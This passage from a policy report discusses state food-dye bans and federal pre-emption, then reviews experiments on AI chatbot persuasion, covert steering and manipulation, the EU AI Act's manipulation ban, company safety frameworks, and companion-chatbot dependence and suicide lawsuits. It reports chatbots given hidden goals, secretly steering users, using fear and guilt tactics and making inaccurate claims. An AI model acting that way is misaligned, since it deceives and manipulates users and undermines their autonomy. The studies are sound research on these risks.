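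The best evidence of the state laws' influence concerns the voluntary phase-out of dyes, which the FDA announced on April 22, 2025, four weeks after West Virginia enacted its law. Kennedy praised the state that month for putting pressure on food and drink makers, according to MetroNews' *Federal judge orders preliminary injunction on West Virginia’s food dye ban*. He already opposed the dyes, so state laws probably did more to persuade companies to cooperate than to change federal opinion.

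A large state can change a national recipe and a small one usually cannot, probably because losing a large state's sales costs a manufacturer more. California has about 11.5% of the American population and West Virginia about 0.5%. If a snack earns $10 million in profit a year nationally, spread evenly by population, losing California would cost $1.15 million a year and losing West Virginia $50,000. A manufacturer that could remove a dye for $500,000 a year would do so to keep selling in California, but if only West Virginia banned the dye, it would stop selling there. Several small states with similar bans could together have as much influence as California, so the 17 enacted bills matter more together than any one of them does alone.

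Companies' behavior fits this account only partly. The Consumer Brands Association's only firm promise concerns school meals, a market that California and West Virginia had already regulated. That suggests binding state rules mattered, but school food is also where companies can most easily yield to public pressure. Companies made their national pledges after the FDA's request, while customers and retailers were also pressing them, so nobody can credit a specific share of the reformulation to the states. Some drink makers had already replaced the oil so they could sell abroad.

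### The patchwork and Congress

Food companies object that they sell nationally and cannot follow 50 sets of rules. In a July 2026 letter published by the National Pork Producers Council (2026), industry groups warned that a "growing patchwork of state laws" would impose conflicting obligations on manufacturers, retailers and farmers. They said they were not defending the status quo and wanted Congress to set a science-based national framework.

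The objection to differing state rules is stronger against warning labels than against bans. A company with suitable substitutes can satisfy every state ban with one recipe that leaves out all the banned ingredients, although the strictest states would then in effect set the recipe for the whole country. By contrast, Texas and Louisiana require warnings with different text and formats, starting on different dates, and a package that carried both would confuse shoppers in other states.

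In April 2026 Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, released a draft of the *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or FRESH Act. It would override the patchwork of state laws on the GRAS process, additive bans and ingredient warnings, according to Food Safety Magazine. It would also exclude "common food ingredients" from the definition of a food additive, and require the FDA to set up a program for assessing chemicals by September 30, 2026, and publish a list of priorities a year later. A House subcommittee debated it on April 29 along with 27 other food bills. In August the Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation (2026), the Harvard center that houses the food law clinic, was still analyzing it as a proposal.

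The bill's opponents include many of the people who fought for the state laws. Jesse Gabriel, the California legislator who wrote both of that state's acts, said in The New Lede's *An industry-backed “Trojan horse” bill would trample state food safety laws* (2026) that the federal government had been "asleep at the switch" for decades and would now move "from inaction to obstruction". The Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation says that states passed "pure food" laws in the late 19th century, before any federal food safety statute existed. More than 80 groups signed a letter to Congress against limiting state powers. The opposition crosses party lines, and Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, told the New York Times that he had removed pre-emption from his Better Food Disclosure Act after objections from "MAHA moms".

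The states' reply is persuasive about timing. If the FRESH Act displaced state bans at once, the bans would end before the FDA had published a list of chemicals to assess. The industry's case for one national standard is reasonable once a national review has taken place. A compromise would let each state ban stand until the FDA finished a new review of that substance. It would have to specify a new review, because the cancellation clause in the Texas law did not, and the state's health department read that clause as exempting ingredients the FDA had approved decades ago.

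## Persuasion by AI: what the experiments show and what the rules assume

The states that banned food dyes relied on studies that disagree about whether dyes change children's behavior much. The evidence that chatbots can change political opinions is firmer. Several large trials since 2025 have found that a chatbot instructed to change people's minds can do so, on average, in about ten minutes. Researchers disagree about whether such conversations happen often enough in ordinary life to matter. Lawmakers also have to decide which kinds of persuasion are harmful, since someone who changes their vote after hearing accurate arguments has not been injured. That question rarely came up with additives, because effects such as tumors are always bad.

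### How chatbots change opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

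The team varied the features that had worried commentators. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and instructing the model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. In general, chatbots changed people's minds more when they made a larger number of checkable claims.

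Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers rated 466,769 claims using a model with web search, after checking that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

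The false claims were probably a by-product and not the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. If that holds generally, developers could make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Accuracy rules would then protect people from false information but not from persuasion.

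In December 2025, when Science published that study, Nature published a companion paper by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

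Americans may have been harder to move because they already had firm opinions of both candidates. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

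### Whether AI persuades better than people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of AI, a tenth of the small effect of food dyes in the Southampton trial. AI and people could both be persuasive, so this does not mean that AI fails to persuade.

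The studies behind the average also differed widely, and about 76% of the variation in their results reflected real differences rather than chance. Some 40% of the participants read single messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models that were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. Another 48% came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one of its experiments, a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than a professionally made campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds, which is a harder comparison than a stranger typing replies.

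The meta-analysis also included *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, its advantage over people was too small to distinguish from chance.

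The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a calculation error and changing the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The corrected result is closer to those of the other experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

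*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) made the most demanding comparison, testing newer models against several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The people included the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how far AI was ahead.

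| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This also helps explain the earlier studies, because in Salvi's debates the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which took away most of this advantage.

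In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so studies of single messages understate how persuasive chatbots can be.

The timing of the measurement makes the largest difference. In those experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When participants in the 2026 comparison were contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. A study that measures opinion only at the end of the conversation therefore reports the effect when it is largest.

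### Actions and manipulation

Changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. Chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

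The settings that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the signatures they gained came mainly from existing supporters. An estimate of AI's political influence based on opinions alone could therefore miss its effect on turnout or donations.

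In the June 2026 comparison, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

These experiments all tested argument or appeals, but regulators are more worried about manipulation, influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, tested manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. One group read information cards that favored one side. A second chatted with Gemini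 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. A third chatted with the same model after the researchers had also told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when told to use them and in 9% when given only the hidden goal. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on policy, but the extra manipulation made no significant difference. On investment, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences. On health, it changed more people's minds than the other two conditions did. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it influences people.

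Experiments like these cannot measure serious harm, because ethics rules forbid researchers to cause it. The supplements, investment funds and political nonprofits in the Google DeepMind study were fictitious, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. Experiments within such limits have still produced some evidence of harmful choices. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when not told which tactics to use.

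### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in most of these trials were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use one for their own purposes. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

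Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion changed support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the open conversation changed it by an estimated 21 percentage points.

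The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention. Among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because the assistant devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to the subject, compared with 212 in the open version. Users of the covert assistant also rated it as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

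This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, but it covers only one policy and one method. The study used a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more openings than it would normally have. But the assistant's instructions were cautious, and it had no special training in persuasion. A company willing to take more risk might have more influence, at least until its users noticed. In May 2025, the public noticed at once when the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including some about baseball.

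### From a laboratory effect to an election

The effect on an electorate can be roughly estimated by multiplying the initial shift, the share of it that lasts until people vote, and the share of voters exposed. If a chatbot persuades 4% of the voters it talks with to switch candidates, half of them stay persuaded, and 10% of voters have such a conversation, the overall shift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points. In an election with 5 million voters, 10,000 would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 points, which is enough to reverse only a very close result.

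The 4 points in this example are votes, but the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues measured were on a preference scale. A small move along that scale changes the vote only of people who were already close to the middle, so treating the laboratory figure as votes probably exaggerates the effect.

Exposure is harder to estimate. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. If all of them had a persuasive conversation, the shift in the example would rise to 0.42 points. That is an upper bound under these assumptions, because someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close, or what a ballot measure would do, has not heard a one-sided argument. The 0.42 figure also depends on every chatbot favoring the same side. If 60% of the persuasive conversations favored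 one candidate and 40% the other, most of the effect would cancel out, leaving a shift of 0.08 points.

Records of what people ask chatbots suggest less exposure than the poll does. Velez and colleagues cited an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Claude's American conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. The poll and the records are compatible, because a person who asks about a ballot once in 200 conversations counts fully in the poll, even though only 0.5% of that person's conversations are about voting.

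How much of the effect lasts depends mostly on when the conversation takes place. If only 14% of it remains, as in the follow-up after five to ten months, the upper bound of 0.42 points falls to about 0.12. A campaign would do better to reach voters in the last week, or to reach them repeatedly. Nobody has yet shown how much the effects of repeated open persuasion add up.

### What Article 5 forbids

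The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2, 2025. To establish a violation, an authority must show that an AI system used a forbidden technique, that the technique distorted behavior, and that the distortion caused significant harm.

The ban covers subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude lawful persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. A chatbot that openly argues for a party with accurate facts therefore falls outside the ban, although factual argument changed opinions most in the trials. A chatbot that gets 30% of its facts wrong is a harder case. If its errors are a by-product of making many claims, as the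 evidence suggests, an authority would struggle to call them purposeful.

Distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The authority does not need to prove that the company intended this, because the article also covers techniques that have this effect. A changed opinion counts only if it leads to a decision, such as a purchase or a vote.

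The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group. The Commission's guidelines mention physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They direct authorities to consider how severe and widespread the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are. Losing one's savings to a bad investment clearly qualifies, but voting for a different candidate is harder to fit into these categories. Even if covert persuasion changed an election result, an authority would have to explain whom the persuasion had harmed and how.

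The basic income experiment shows how demanding the test is. An assistant that follows secret instructions and hides its aim from users for eight weeks is plausibly using a manipulative technique. But support for the policy changed by about 1 point, the true change could have been zero, and holding a different view of basic income is not a significant harm. Sabour and colleagues' experiments on financial choices fit the article much better.

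Akbulut and colleagues pointed out that the EU's rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argued that developers also need to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, since they can observe this before release. In their own results, more frequent attempts did not reliably come with more influence, which weakens the case for measuring attempts as a substitute for outcomes. But an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning may be wrong even when it fails, and a rule against attempts would be easier to enforce.

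The burden of proof falls on the authorities, as it did on the FDA before 1958. A company can release a persuasive chatbot without getting permission or first showing that it is safe from this kind of harm. Since August 2, 2025, violators have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator announced a fine for manipulation in the first months after that date. Companies may be complying, but the three-part test and the difficulty of seeing private conversations are also good explanations.

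### What the companies track

AI companies also set their own rules, in frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test new models for and the precautions they will take if a model crosses a threshold. Persuasion was one of four categories tracked in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, and in 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk in that category. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list, saying it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

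Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company published its first results with Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods in detail.

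The companies disagree partly about what kind of problem persuasion is. OpenAI in effect treated it as misuse, which a company can detect and stop after release, while Google DeepMind treated it as an ability of the model that developers should measure beforehand. The trials give some support to OpenAI's view, because the persuasive effect depends heavily on the model's instructions and on getting people into a conversation. But a company that drops the category has less reason to run the tests and publish them, which leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging whether the decision was right.

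Neither approach covers models that anyone can download and modify. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same without any company's permission.

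Both frameworks are voluntary, and either company can change its own at any time, though European law limits this freedom somewhat. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, requires signatories with the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Google both signed it in 2025, so in Europe OpenAI must assess a risk it had dropped from its own list.

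### Acting before anyone has shown harm

Regulators who wait for proof of harm in a real election might never get it. A randomized trial would need about a million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point shift in an evenly divided vote. Asking people how they voted last time would reduce that number, but researchers still couldn't easily afford the trial. The field experiment had a margin of error of almost 3 points either way on the payment proposal, so it could not have detected an effect that size. As in rat studies of rare tumors, finding no effect would do little to rule out a small one.

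Regulators have other reasons to act early. Nobody can rerun an election after discovering that a chatbot influenced it. Within minutes, an AI company can change the instructions of an assistant that millions of people use, whereas a food company needs time to produce and ship a new recipe. Those who favor acting early can add that AI's persuasive ability has grown quickly and that laboratory results already show a large effect on people who talk with a chatbot.

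The free-speech objection to a rule against persuasive AI is that it would restrict political persuasion, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The trials suggest that chatbots persuade people about politics mainly by offering facts and arguments, so the rule would keep people from hearing arguments because those arguments are effective. It would also restrict useful conversations. Velez and colleagues cited a review of nine trials in which talking with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A rule limited to inaccurate persuasion would require the government to decide which political claims are true, and the politicians who write such rules have an interest in the answer.

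Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to make companies reveal what they trained a model to do, make chatbots identify themselves as AI, and limit political outreach. In the United States, limits on outreach would restrict political speech directly and would probably face strict scrutiny. Disclosure rules compel speech, but they are easier to defend because "You are talking to an AI" is more likely to count as factual and uncontroversial than the vague Texas food warning. Still, disclosure may not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that researchers have not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, and participants in the Nature experiments changed their minds even though they knew what the chatbot was for.

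The threshold formula treats covert steering and open persuasion differently, though the debate often doesn't. A ban on companies secretly instructing a general-purpose assistant to favor a candidate could make sense even if harm is unlikely, because little of value would be lost. Outsiders could also help enforce it by putting the same questions to a chatbot over time and checking whether its answers shift. A ban on chatbots that campaign openly would need much stronger evidence of harm, because it would silence lawful argument. Regulators therefore have a stronger case for banning covert steering, even though it had almost no measurable effect in the experiments and open persuasion had a large one.

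## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

Most participants in the persuasion trials talked with a chatbot once, for a few minutes, whereas people who use a companion chatbot return to it repeatedly. A companion chatbot is any AI system that someone uses to meet social needs through a continuing relationship, for example as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Services such as Replika and Character.AI exist for this purpose, but ordinary assistants can take on the same role. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% said they had looked to AI for company, conversation or emotional support within the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of those users had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

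Lawmakers worry mainly about emotional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. Defenders of companion chatbots say that many users are lonely and feel better after a conversation. There is evidence for both claims, and both could be true of the same person.

### What the randomized trials found

The best evidence that companion chatbots help comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching online videos. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes the effect as temporary and strongest when users feel heard. These experiments show that a conversation can make someone feel better that day, but not how months of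 such conversations affect them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. Some participants typed, some spoke with a version of ChatGPT that had a neutral, professional voice, and some spoke with a version that had a more expressive voice. Within each of these groups, participants discussed anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

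The differences between conditions were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, and less lonely by 0.04 points or less on a scale from 1 to 4. The adjustment makes this comparison less reliable, because the voices led people to talk for longer. Conversations on personal topics left people a little lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely than they began it, and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

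The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but individuals ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes and chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but cannot account for people who talked to the chatbot more because their lives got worse during the month.

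Reverse causation of this kind can produce a strong link between heavy use and loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others become heavy users. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) will be lonely, compared with only 12% of the light users.

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning the features that might cause dependence. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself, while the least was cold and formal. They had 2,028 adults talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single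 conversation and answered questions a month later.

Participants at first found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users of these versions also scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment that grew from week to week. They scored 10 points higher on feeling understood, though that feeling declined over time. The researchers compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

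These are the strongest findings that design can increase attachment, though the size of the danger is still unclear. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and sadness at losing a pleasant daily conversation is not a disorder. The moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so a rule aimed only at the most extreme designs would miss the ones that increase attachment most. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking.

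*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that researchers who doubt companions are inherently addictive can cite. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the average effect of food dyes in the Southampton trial. It is therefore good evidence against a large average effect but weak evidence against a small one.

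### A year of use, and what surveys can show

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and contacted them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, those who used the chatbot more intensively, used it more for companionship or confided in it more spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot for a year.

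The association is small. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and people who spent one standard deviation less time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying these gives a reduction in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end in an analysis that controlled for later use.

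The order of events is also uncertain, because the second survey measured in-person time and well-being at the same time as chatbot use. Someone who became depressed could have withdrawn from friends and then turned to Character.AI. Only 439 of the original participants (37%) answered the second survey. Most of the others had left the platform the researchers recruited from, but those who answered had started with lower well-being and had used the chatbot less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure but acknowledge that unmeasured ones may remain.

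Most earlier studies are shorter or collect data only once. Zhang and colleagues cite one-time surveys, brief experiments and interviews. Some of these studies associate companion chatbots with greater loneliness, and others with less.

A survey taken at one time cannot show whether AI made its users lonely, whether lonely people sought it out, or whether something else, such as moving to a new city, caused both. It can show how common a behavior is, though the result depends on the wording of the questions. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than twice the share that Kirk and colleagues found among British adults. The respondents differed in age and country, and may also have understood "companion" differently.

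### What an average can hide

Studies of dependence are hard to combine because they measure different things. Fang and colleagues asked whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people were when the week's conversations ended. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the chatbot had become part of daily life, and a contented user could also score high on that measure.

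A person can also be both dependent and less lonely. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues that sorted users into types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but showed more signs of problematic use. A regulator could count these users as a success or a failure, depending on whether it looked only at loneliness or only at dependence.

Average effects are a poor guide to rare, severe harm. The dye trials had the same problem with sensitive children, but here the vulnerable group may be much smaller. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of 981 people would have a 37% chance of including nobody affected. If such a trial found no serious harm, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one in 327, or roughly 30,000 people on a service with 10 million users. Ethics rules also keep such cases out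 of trials, as they did in the experiments on manipulation.

The trials may also have enrolled the wrong people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, and after a week the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had used companions before became more dependent. The large trials and the year-long study also covered adults, while the strictest laws protect children.

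Interviews offer some insight into the minority of users hidden by the averages. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users describe turning to a companion more and more for reassurance and becoming upset when its behavior changed. One felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be "no one else" to talk to. That account fits both explanations, since the loneliness may have come first and the habit may have made the loneliness harder to escape.

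### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative died by suicide. *Governor's Veto* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, describes two of these cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot on Character.AI contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleged that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

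These are allegations, and as evidence they resemble case reports in medicine. A doctor who sees an unusual reaction in one patient can alert others to a possible danger but cannot tell how common it is or whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Suicide usually has several causes, and people in distress may be especially likely to seek out a chatbot. The number of cases alone also cannot show whether chatbots contribute to suicide. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,000 suicides a year would be expected among a service's 10 million users even if it had no influence on anyone.

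Case reports can still justify action, because investigators can often read what the chatbot wrote to a person in crisis, whereas they cannot trace a tumor to a particular candy. A company should prevent replies that encourage self-harm whether or not researchers can detect a rise in deaths. The cases are much weaker evidence about the risks of ordinary companionship, which may carry little of that danger.

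Some users say companion chatbots helped them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened to these users without the chatbot. But their reports do mean that removing companions could also lead to deaths, a possibility that the lawsuits cannot reveal.

### California's first law

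California has tried several ways of acting on this evidence:

| Bill | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Crisis protocol, disclosures and yearly reports | Signed October 13, 2025; reports begin July 1, 2027 |
| AB 1064 | No companions for children unless not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
| SB 1119 | Risk assessments, time limits, barred outputs and audits | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties begin July 1, 2027 |
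| AB 2023 | Assembly counterpart to SB 1119 | On the inactive file since August 30, 2026 |
| AB 1988 | Pause in conversation after repeated signs of crisis | Final committee hearing canceled in June 2026 |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than how a company advertises it, so it probably covers many general-purpose chatbots. It excludes simple voice assistants, video game characters that cannot discuss sensitive subjects, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

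An operator must tell users that they are talking with an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the details of that protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

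The law also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting July 1, 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The office will publish the results. These will be the first regular public figures of their kind in California, but they will be easy to misread. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one company's software recognizes and refers 900 of them while the other's recognizes and refers 300. The first company will look more dangerous because it reports three times as many referrals, even though its software is better at finding people in trouble. Companies do not have to report how many users they have or what happened to the people they referred.

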